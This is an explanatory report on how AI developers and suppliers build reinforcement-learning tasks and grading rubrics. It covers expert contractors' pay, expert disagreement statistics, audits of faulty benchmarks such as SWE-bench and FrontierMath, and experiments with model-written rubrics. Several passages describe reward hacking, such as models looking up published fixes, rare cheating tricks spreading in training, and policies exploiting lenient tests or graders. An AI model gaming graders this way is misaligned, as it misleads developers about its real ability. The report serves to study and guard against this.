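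A task with no successes might also be impossible. The expert may have left out a file or made a mistake in the reference answer. To find out, the builder asks a second expert for a blind solve, an attempt made without seeing the solution. If the grader passes that attempt, the task is feasible and the grader accepts at least one correct answer that its author didn't write.

The interviewees mentioned blind solves for tasks that models always fail, but there is a case for using them more widely. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts, an impossible task has a 47% chance of recording at least one success in 64 attempts, so it would often meet the buyer's minimum.

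For code, a program can do part of this work. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind *SWE-rebench*, a collection of programming tasks taken from public projects, and expect that large developers do something similar. The program runs a project's tests before and after applying the programmers' own fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every test that failed passes afterwards, and no other test breaks. Together with earlier filters, this check reduced 450,000 proposed code changes to 21,336 tasks. It shows that each task has a solution the tests accept, but not that the tests reject bad solutions.

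The interviewees were most concerned about reward hacking. In a programming task, the model may search the web for a published solution or look in the project's version history for the fix. Builders have to find and block these shortcuts, which one founder said takes "many many iterations". Foody says Mercor checks for this by running the target model ten times, scoring the attempts, and having both software and people examine whether the scores are deserved. The aim is a rubric that would rank 100 attempts in the same order as human experts would.

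Reading ten attempts is enough to expose a common fault, but a trick that the model uses in 2% of its attempts will be missing from all ten 82% of the time. Training can then make that trick common, so someone has to keep reading attempts after training starts. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, has criticized environment suppliers from a buyer's perspective. Her complaints, listed by the newsletter Latent Space in June 2026, include suppliers who don't read attempts, have no experts in the field, or build environments that let the model notice it is being tested.

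Tasks also become less useful as the policy improves, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time. The policy still learns from the task at that point, since the formula from Rad and colleagues implies that it improves about three quarters as fast as it would at 50%. The better reason to drop the task is that the policy has little left to gain from it, and the same computing time could go to a harder one.

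The last check is whether contractors do the work themselves. A neolab researcher asked how a manager can be sure that they are "not just using LLMs". Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software partly for this reason, and a spokeswoman confirmed that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint carried in January 2026. The software can't detect a chatbot used on a contractor's phone. If a model writes the criteria, the developer pays expert rates for a model's judgment, and any mistake that the writing model shares with the one being trained goes uncorrected.

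The rule allows some use of AI, which makes it harder to enforce. Foody said experts should "definitely" use models to fill an environment with documents. But he wants people to write the tasks and criteria, because a model asked to list its own mistakes might get half of them wrong. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is the hard part.

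### Mechanize's case against cheap tasks

How much care a task deserves depends partly on the cost of training on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put that cost at about $2,400. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells environments and gains if developers pay more for them.

In their calculation, one attempt uses 500,000 tokens and costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

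The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. In the company's experience, attempts in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens. That gives a total of $480, which explains the article's other figure of roughly $500 per task at the time. The five runs are an assumption. With 16 attempts per group, the forecast falls from $2,400 to $600. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use this price because a developer could sell the computing time instead of training with it, but it is a fair measure only if customers would buy the extra time.

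A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a rough estimate of $10 to $1,000 for the cost of a hard programming task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. One commenter thought this was 10 or 100 times too low. Mechanize's figure is plausible, but nobody outside the large developers seems to know the cost to within a factor of ten.

Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to pay $100 for a task that will use $2,400 of computing time. Data and computing power complement each other, so saving money on data can waste much more money on computing. This is a good reason to avoid bad tasks but a weaker reason to buy expensive ones, because the argument doesn't show how much quality another $1,000 buys. Developers can also discard bad tasks early. At Mechanize's own prices, 16 trial attempts cost $120, and a task dropped after one run has used $480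 of computing time instead of $2,400.

The article predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and replace masses of low-paid contractors with full-time experts. Prices have moved at most part of the way toward that level. They ranged from $200 to $2,000 per task in early 2026, and Foody's example a few months later was $2,000. Contractors still do most of the work, though some now earn high hourly rates.

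### The experts and their working conditions

*This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a Mercor contractor and physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model about situations from her own practice, both as a patient would and in a doctor's terms. A parent might ask, for instance, whether a child with a cough or fever should see a doctor. She looks for anything misleading, alarmist or unsafe in the answer and writes a better version. Mercor's experts also agree on a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade the model's answers. A rubric for the fever question might give points for asking the child's age and deduct them for ruling out serious illness without knowing it.

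Chiao says that experienced doctors also get a gut feeling from sitting with a patient that goes beyond the history and the lab values. A rubric for written answers cannot capture that feeling. Experts may also disagree about what is good. Mercor hired writers from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier, and Foody told CNN that this was difficult because people laugh at different things.

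In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. His other figures suggest that few of them work at any one time. In the Sequoia talk, he said the network's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. That averages half an hour per person over three months, or the work of about 4,800 people full-time. The *Wall Street Journal* figure of 30,000 contractors hired in 2025 is probably a better guide to the size of the active workforce.

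Even so, the business is growing quickly. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of office software. Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the model works (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In November, investors put another $750 million into Mercor (CNA, 2026, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports Foody's claim that Mercor had $250 million in gross sales in the latest month. It also gives valuations for two of Mercor's rivals, about $29 billion for Scale AI, as of June 2025, and $24 billion for Surge AI.

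Advertised pay varies widely. In October 2026 recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and software engineers up to $120, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count of listings open to US residents by the job board AITraining.jobs, found median rates in law, medicine and finance of $300 at one company and $24 at another in the four weeks to 4 December. In an essay summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the researcher Julián Posada notes that Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American physicians and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Contractors may receive less than these advertised rates.

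One reason is that platforms limit the time they pay for. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist says her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and she got no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and Infobae reports that almost all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes pay cuts for running over time. The same complaint recurs across companies and investigators, though workers with grievances may be more willing to give interviews.

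Some of these disputes are in court. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not given final approval. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit accuse Mercor of wrongly treating lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors and of deducting hours before paying them. Mercor has asked for individual arbitration.

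Nobody in these reports measured how time pressure affects the tasks. It seems likely to make them worse, because the careful parts of the job are slow and a client can't easily see whether they were done. A lawyer with an hour can write the obvious criteria, but she may not have time to think of a second correct answer or to try to cheat her own rubric. She also has more reason to let a chatbot do the work. The communications specialist said that team leaders rarely replied when workers asked about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines. Workers who get no reply must guess or abandon the task, and if they guess differently, the same answer can earn different scores. Only audits of finished tasks can show how often such faults reach the buyer.

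## How far experts agree, and how often tasks are faulty

Someone has to decide which answers should pass before anyone can audit a task, and two qualified people often decide differently. Some of these disagreements come from mistakes, but others are differences of professional opinion that more checking would not remove. Most public evidence comes from benchmarks because most training tasks are confidential.

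### How often experts agree

Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, communication and attention to context, and each carries between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI also asked 186 physicians to judge whether replies met such criteria, to test how consistently physicians apply them. The benchmark includes their 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairs of one reply and one criterion.

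Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, so a pair agreed about 77.5% of the time. That sounds high, but the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would agree on 65% of cases. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

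$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For HealthBench, kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

Studies of model graders often use macro-F1 instead. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with and the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages this figure with the corresponding one for "not met". A grader that called everything "met" would agree with HealthBench's physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the conversation's theme.

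These verdicts cover only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. They don't show how often a second physician would agree about the thousands of other criteria, each of which applies to a single conversation.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected criteria of that narrower kind for Scale AI. Its 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. A second expert reviewed and edited each draft, and an independent expert later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Experts agreed less about whether an answer met the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts marked the same answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.589 and a macro-F1 of 0.813. GPT-4.1's agreement with the same two experts averaged 0.605 and 0.802.

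PRBench's kappa may be higher partly because authors were told to write criteria that most readers would judge the same way. But PRBench also differs from HealthBench in its fields, answers and graders. The 93.9% has a separate weakness, because the expert read a finished list. If she had written her own list first, she might have included things the author left out.

For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks from their own jobs. At least three people reviewed each task. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other professionals in the same occupation ranked whole pieces of unlabelled work by models and by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour.

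GDPval scores a grader's verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where H₁ and H₂ are their scores, so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader. Two people choosing among the three outcomes at random would average 56%. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. Long experience therefore doesn't guarantee more consistent comparisons, although GDPval's spreadsheets, slides and reports are much harder to compare than short answers.

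Experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. In GRPO training, all the attempts in a group come from the same policy and may be close in quality, so experts would probably agree less on how to rank them than the GDPval figure suggests.

### What an agreement score can show

Developers often say that a model grader agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another. The meaning of this claim depends on why the experts disagree.

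If every HealthBench case has a correct verdict and each physician independently misses it 13% of the time, two physicians would disagree on about 22.5% of cases, which matches the observed rate. Under these assumptions, a grader that was always right would agree with any one physician only 87% of the time. A grader that agreed with physicians 77.5% of the time, as often as they agree with one another, would be wrong in 13% of its verdicts.

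Now suppose that physicians are unanimous on 55% of cases and divide evenly on the other 45% because they hold different professional views. Two of them would again split on 22.5% of cases. But no grader could agree with a randomly chosen physician more than 77.5% of the time, so a grader that reached 77.5% would have no room to improve. The agreement score is the same in both situations, so a developer can't tell from it which one applies.

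Mistakes that experts share make the problem worse, because a grader that repeats them scores higher than one that corrects them. Agreement among models has the same weakness. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models judging GDPval tasks agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, but they may have similar tastes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel of three leading models matched human graders about as well as humans match one another, but they still call the panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth".

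Combining several experts' judgments greatly reduces mistakes. If each physician is right 87% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 95% of the time. But when experts disagree because their views differ, combining their judgments hides information. If the profession divides 60 to 40, a large panel's majority will always side with the 60%, and the training data will treat the other 40% as wrong. Recording the average instead preserves the size of the split but loses the reasons for it. If half a panel of lawyers would advise a client to settle and the other half would go to trial, a vague letter that avoids the question might score as well as one that recommends either course.

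A developer can sometimes avoid such disagreement by adding the fact that would settle the matter, such as how much risk the client will accept. HealthBench offers some evidence that missing facts are a common cause of disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. The graders disagreed on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was a medical question without a settled answer, and on 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

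Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference to how often physicians disagreed. This may be because many criteria cover how a reply handles uncertainty rather than which treatment is right, and physicians who would treat a patient differently can agree that a reply was suitably cautious. They disagreed least often on criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most often on criteria about asking for more context (30.0%).

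Filling the gaps would prevent only some of the splits. If it reduced the 28.0% split rate to 13%, the overall rate among the tagged cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would reduce splits even less. Differences between individual physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the seven most unusual graders lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points.

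Most of the disagreement depends on the particular reply and criterion. The data can't show how much of it is error, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies on two occasions and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians are similar, a good part of their disagreement is inconsistency, which averaging would reduce.

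### Audits of benchmarks

This kind of disagreement arises even when a task is sound. In 2026 OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks and Epoch AI corrected a mathematics benchmark of its own, both looking for tasks that almost anyone would consider faulty. The samples differ too much to compare the reported percentages directly.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed in depth | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole set |
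|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which a model often failed | About 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which a filter had flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 | 42% |

Both coding benchmarks come from real changes to software projects. The model reads a description of a fault or missing feature and edits the code. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The project's own programmers wrote these tests to check their own change, so the tests may reject a different change that works equally well.

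To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Despite the earlier screening, they found that 35.5% of the 138 had tests that required details the description didn't mention, 18.8% had tests for features it didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other faults.

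In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another, the original change fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% is probably far higher than the rate for the full set. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody re-examined the other 362. Impossible tests are probably rare among those 362, since o3 passed them consistently, but tests that accept bad solutions could be common.

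A model can also pass a faulty task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter name it had memorized from the project's release notes. The tests required that name, but the task description left it out. Environment builders who accept a task after one success in 64 attempts could therefore keep one that a model can solve only if it has memorized such details.

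OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter checked all the tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher who made the final decisions judged 200 broken (27% of all public tasks). A separate review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, found 249 broken (34%). The estimate could be too low because it leaves out any faulty tasks the filter didn't flag, or too high because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may be quicker to find fault.

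The two reviews differed most over tests that are too lenient. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and the researcher put it at 4.1%. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, based on one person's audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is roughly compatible with OpenAI's 30%, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

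*Veritas* (2026) searches more directly for lenient grading. The researchers removed one part of the official fix for each of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. For 36 tasks, the incomplete fix still got full marks. In Agents' Last Exam, which covers other professional work, 27 of the 82 grading programs they examined accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One of these programs grades a list of genes but ignores any that don't belong there, so adding extra genes doesn't lower the score.

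Errors were common even in FrontierMath, which should be easier to grade because expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a full human review was to follow. As a result, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of problems in June, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A page on systems-analysis.ru breaks this down into 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The 42% may include less serious errors than those flagged in May. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer checking an answer independently has to do nearly as much work as the author.

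### Audits of training tasks

Suppliers build many training tasks the same way they build benchmark tasks. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 75 prompts and a separate training set of 1,000. Surge AI produced both with the same process, in which a second expert reviewed each prompt and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. If such a process lets faults into a benchmark, it probably lets them into the training set too.

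The effect on training depends on the fault. An impossible task only wastes computing time, but a test that requires a function name the task never mentions can do more harm. If one attempt in 16 happens to use that name, GRPO strongly reinforces that attempt and discourages the other 15, including any that solved the problem. Lenient tests reinforce incomplete work. More attempts pass them, so a developer who looks only at success rates may mistake a task with lenient tests for a good one.

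The most thorough public audit of a training set is in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026), which examines SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks from real software projects. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for reasonable fixes that the tests would reject, and counted a task as faulty only after running such a fix and seeing it fail the tests. They found such a fix for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). Both models upheld the verdict for 963 of these, and only one did for the other 128.

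The 48% rate covers all the usable tasks in the set, but it doesn't mean those tasks are impossible. The tests for a listed task reject at least one reasonable fix but may accept many others. The models also decided what counts as reasonable, and an experienced programmer might be stricter. Even so, the rate shows a gap in the automatic check behind *SWE-rebench*, which confirms only that the tests accept the project's own fix. Faulty tasks were also hard to repair, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

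Audits of other kinds of environment are smaller. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) covers 720 tasks on artificial websites built for training. In the unrepaired environments, 12.4% of tasks were marked as feasible but were not. After the researchers applied their own method of checking and repair, the figure was 2.3%. They had an interest in that result, though they confirmed it with a separate program not used in the repairs. For *ProbeAgent* (2026), researchers checked a random sample of 20 environments by hand and found six faulty. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had an unclear output format, such as a check for exact spacing that the instructions never specified. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

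A builder can also give the answer away by accident. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training environment where a model diagnoses faults in computing jobs. In an early version, information attached to the prompts revealed the answers, and a simple keyword rule got a perfect score. After the builder fixed this, the same rule scored 0.296.

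The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an internal check on a mixture of artificial and purchased tasks. The developer had an agent try to cheat each grader and dropped every task where it succeeded. SWE-Gym's 48% is an uncertain guide to purchased tasks, because its tests come from old software projects and not from experts writing for a model. But experts did write FrontierMath's problems for models, and 42% of those problems needed correction or removal.

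## Experiments on who writes the grading criteria

Expert rubrics are expensive and can still be faulty, so developers want to know whether a language model could write them instead. An expert can also do part of the work, such as editing a model's draft, grading a hundred examples, or supplying a good answer for the model to turn into criteria. Most experiments with model-written rubrics include some expert input of this kind.

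### Six ways to train on the same questions

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI made the most direct comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on another 1,000.

In five of the six versions, the model being trained made 16 attempts at each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each attempt a single score from 1 to 10 as the reward. These versions differed in what the grader could consult: nothing, a reference answer approved by clinicians, the physicians' rubric, or a model-written rubric. For the model-written rubrics, the researchers asked a stronger model to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label their importance. In one version, the stronger model could also see the reference answer. The sixth version had no grader, and the model learned to copy expert answers through supervised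 fine-tuning.

| What the policy learned from | Expert input | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | Answers | 20.4% |
| A plain mark from 1 to 10 | None | 23.9% |
| A mark against a reference answer | Answers | 31.7% |
| A mark guided by a model-written rubric | None | 32.0% |
| A mark guided by a model-written rubric based on the reference answer | Answers | 35.9% |
| A mark guided by the physicians' rubric | Criteria | 34.8% |

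Experts contributed to neither reward, so the difference between 23.9% and 32.0% shows the effect of having a rubric at all. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criteria itself, in a separate set of runs, the score was 32.7%, so the gain does not seem to depend on the stronger model's medical knowledge reaching the policy through the criteria. Six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the scores ranged only from 31.1% to 34.2%. A grader seems to give more useful marks when it has written criteria, even if it wrote them itself.

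Reference answers also helped. Without a rubric, showing the grader a reference answer raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%. With a rubric, the score rose from 32.0% to 35.9% when the rubric's writer had seen the reference answer. Using the answers to write criteria therefore scored about four points higher than giving them directly to the grader. The 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers is practically the same as the 31.7% for grading against a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric version is significantly better.

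Copying did worst, partly because expert answers don't score well on this test. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) used a different small grader to mark physicians' own answers to 300 HealthBench prompts against the physicians' criteria, and the answers earned 36.6% of the points on average. A model that copied expert answers perfectly might therefore have scored only in the thirties. A physician answering a patient probably leaves out many things that a rubric's author would list, so a policy can outscore physicians' answers without giving better medical advice.

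### Whether the experts were dispensable

The model-written rubrics that used reference answers scored 1.1 points above the physicians' rubrics, which is too small a difference to rank them. Gunjal and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and their two results for what appears to be the same setup, with o3-mini writing the rubrics, differ by 1.3 points (35.9% and 37.2%). Removing the importance labels changed the score by 1.6 points. GPT-4o's rubrics, which used no reference answers, came within 0.6 points of the physicians'.

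The physicians' rubrics also had an advantage, because the test used criteria that physicians had written in the same way. They still didn't perform better, which is the best evidence here for model-written rubrics. The result also goes against Scale AI's interest as a seller of expert labour. However, GPT-4o-mini had to reduce the physicians' criteria to a single mark, and the comparison doesn't include a run that added up the physicians' own points.

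The winning version still depended on experts, because clinicians had approved the reference answers. One question in a larger medical training set, which the team built with the same method, is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The model-written rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion. Without the reference, the model would have had to produce that figure itself, but if the reference is wrong, the rubric rewards the error.

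When the reference answer is thin, the model has to supply more of the grading criteria itself. One question in the team's science set is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that ethanol is the better solvent. The model built a seven-item rubric around it, including four points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A chemist would probably have corrected the question or thrown it out.

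GPT-4o-mini both marked the attempts during training and applied the criteria in the test, so a policy that learned to exploit this grader would score well without being more useful. This can't fully explain the results, since the policy with the plain mark was trained with the same grader and reached only 23.9%. But it may exaggerate the lead over copying, because the copying policy was not trained with this grader.

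The policy was also small by current standards. A weak model often leaves out obvious things that another model can easily list. The best models' attempts may differ mainly in details that only a specialist would notice, and nobody has repeated the six-way comparison with a policy that strong. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that purely synthetic rubrics fall short for demanding work and that expert guidance is crucial.

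### What a model writes without help

Dhole and Agichtein studied rubrics without training a policy on them. They asked Qwen3-14B, another open model, to write criteria for HealthBench prompts, then compared these with the physicians' criteria. When given no examples, the model wrote rubrics that were mostly sensible but generic. By the paper's similarity measure, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close match in the model's rubric, and 56% of the model's criteria had no close match in the physicians'. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off for a close match. A looser one lowers the share of unmatched model criteria to 9%.

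One of their examples shows more clearly what can go wrong. A woman writes that she is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric covers specific emergencies. It rewards advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, and penalises manoeuvres that she could not perform on herself. Most of the model's ten criteria are about urgency and transfer to a hospital.

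The rubric also penalises good advice. Five criteria award a total of 17 points for good advice. The other five carry negative points, as if they described bad advice, but they describe good advice too. For instance, "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" is worth −5. An answer that meets all ten criteria therefore scores 17 − 17 = 0. An answer that meets the other nine but suggests managing complications at home scores 5, so a policy trained on this rubric would learn to give dangerous advice.

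This mistake was probably common. Physicians' answers earned an average of −3.5% under the rubrics the model wrote unaided, against 36.6% under the physicians' own. Showing the model 20 physician-written rubrics for similar questions largely fixed the mistake and raised the average to 40.8%. The rank correlation between the scores from model-written and physician-written rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rubrics put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Some of the unaided model's poor performance therefore came from a formatting error rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

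Matching experts' rubrics is also an imperfect goal. Rewarding the rubric writer partly for similarity to physicians' criteria made its rubrics more like theirs, but the correlation of the resulting scores fell from 0.43 to 0.33. The physicians' rubrics have faults too. The one for the labour question gives seven points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducts ten for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

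### Rubricon, an automatic method

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) try to catch such faults by testing each criterion on real answers. They work for Handshake AI, which supplies expert labour to AI developers. Their three-stage method starts with a task and eight sample answers, five from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and three from a weak one (Llama-3.1-8B).

1. **Generate and select.** GPT-5.1 writes five separate rubrics. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, checks every sample answer against every criterion three times. For each criterion, the software subtracts the weak model's pass rate from the strong model's. If the strong model meets a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model 30% of the time, the difference is 0.5. The rubric with the highest average difference goes forward.
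2. **Add.** GPT-5.1 brings in useful criteria from the four rejected rubrics and adds any requirement of the task that the rubric has missed. It then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook, and an answer intended to meet every criterion. A separate reviewer, also a model, looks for faults in these answers without seeing the rubric. The faults it finds become new criteria.
3. **Prune.** The software deletes any criterion that the weak model meets more often than the strong one by over ten percentage points. It also deletes criteria that an evasive or poor answer could meet.

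The researchers run the second and third stages twice. Comparing the pass rates would probably have revealed the reversed signs in the labour rubric, because a stronger model should avoid dangerous advice more often.

To test whether the generated rubrics resemble expert judgment, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight other models answer each task, then ranked the answers with both the generated and the expert rubric. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.364 for the selected first draft and 0.428 after two rounds. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.428 means that the two rubrics agree about which of two answers is better around 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study has no second set of expert rubrics to show whether 65% is low. Two experts writing separate rubrics might not agree much better, since physicians disagree on more than a fifth of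 verdicts even when they share a criterion.

The method assumes that the strong model's answers are better, so it favours anything GPT-5.1 does more often than Llama, which could include its formatting habits as well as its medical knowledge. Comparing pass rates also cannot identify a mistake that both models make.

Pruning may also remove criteria that don't help to rank today's answers but could still stop a policy from getting worse during training. In a task about a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts, the software deleted a criterion against reassuring the user that the problem can be managed at home, because even an evasive answer would meet it. Little was lost in this case, since the remaining criteria still require an emergency call.

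### The missing comparison in Rubricon

Tkachenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others, using the physicians' criteria. The model scored 73.9% when trained on Rubricon's rubrics and 70.8% when trained on rubrics from an earlier automatic method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition. The 95% interval for the difference, 2.1 to 4.3 points, reflects the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs.

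The starting score was about 61%, so the earlier method had already produced roughly three quarters of the gain. The researchers also had two other models grade the final answers, to check whether the advantage depended on the grader used in training. Rubricon stayed ahead by 2.7 and 3.5 points. But its score ranged from 57.1% with the strictest grader to 73.9% with the most lenient, so the choice of grader changed the score far more than the choice of rubric did.

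The team doesn't report a score for a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics. They must have trained at least one, because they say they chose the training settings by first training on those rubrics. The experiment shows only that Rubricon beat another automatic method, and it could have matched the physicians' rubrics or fallen well short of them.

Experts also contributed to the supposedly automatic rubrics. On HealthBench, both methods received physician-written answers as examples. On PRBench, where Rubricon's agreement with experts was highest, Rubricon received the experts' step-by-step reasoning. The generators did not receive the expert rubrics themselves.

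### Training on rubrics that experts wrote

Surge AI, which also sells expert labour, has published the most detailed account of how to write expert rubrics for training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, by Mehta and colleagues, describes two habits that involve more than knowing the subject.

Before writing any criteria, the rubric writer reads several models' answers and restates what the user really wants. For example, a user might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request might reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

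The author then tests each criterion on the grader. She marks an answer by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader flagged the words "his heart", so the author had to specify which kind of alliteration she meant.

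The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with rubrics made this way, each with 10 to 40 criteria. On tasks left out of training, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger from the same family met 73.9% without this training. The trained model also improved by 8.4 points on Meta's AdvancedIF and by 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. Other teams designed both tests, so these gains don't depend on Surge's own criteria.

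These gains show that expert rubrics work, but nobody trained the same model on model-written rubrics for the same 900 tasks. Mehta and colleagues point out that their 8.4-point gain exceeds the 6.7 points that He and colleagues gained on AdvancedIF with synthetic rubrics, but acknowledge that the two studies used different models and training methods. They also made only one training run. The check with edited answers could work equally well on model-written criteria, so part of the benefit may come from the testing rather than the expert.

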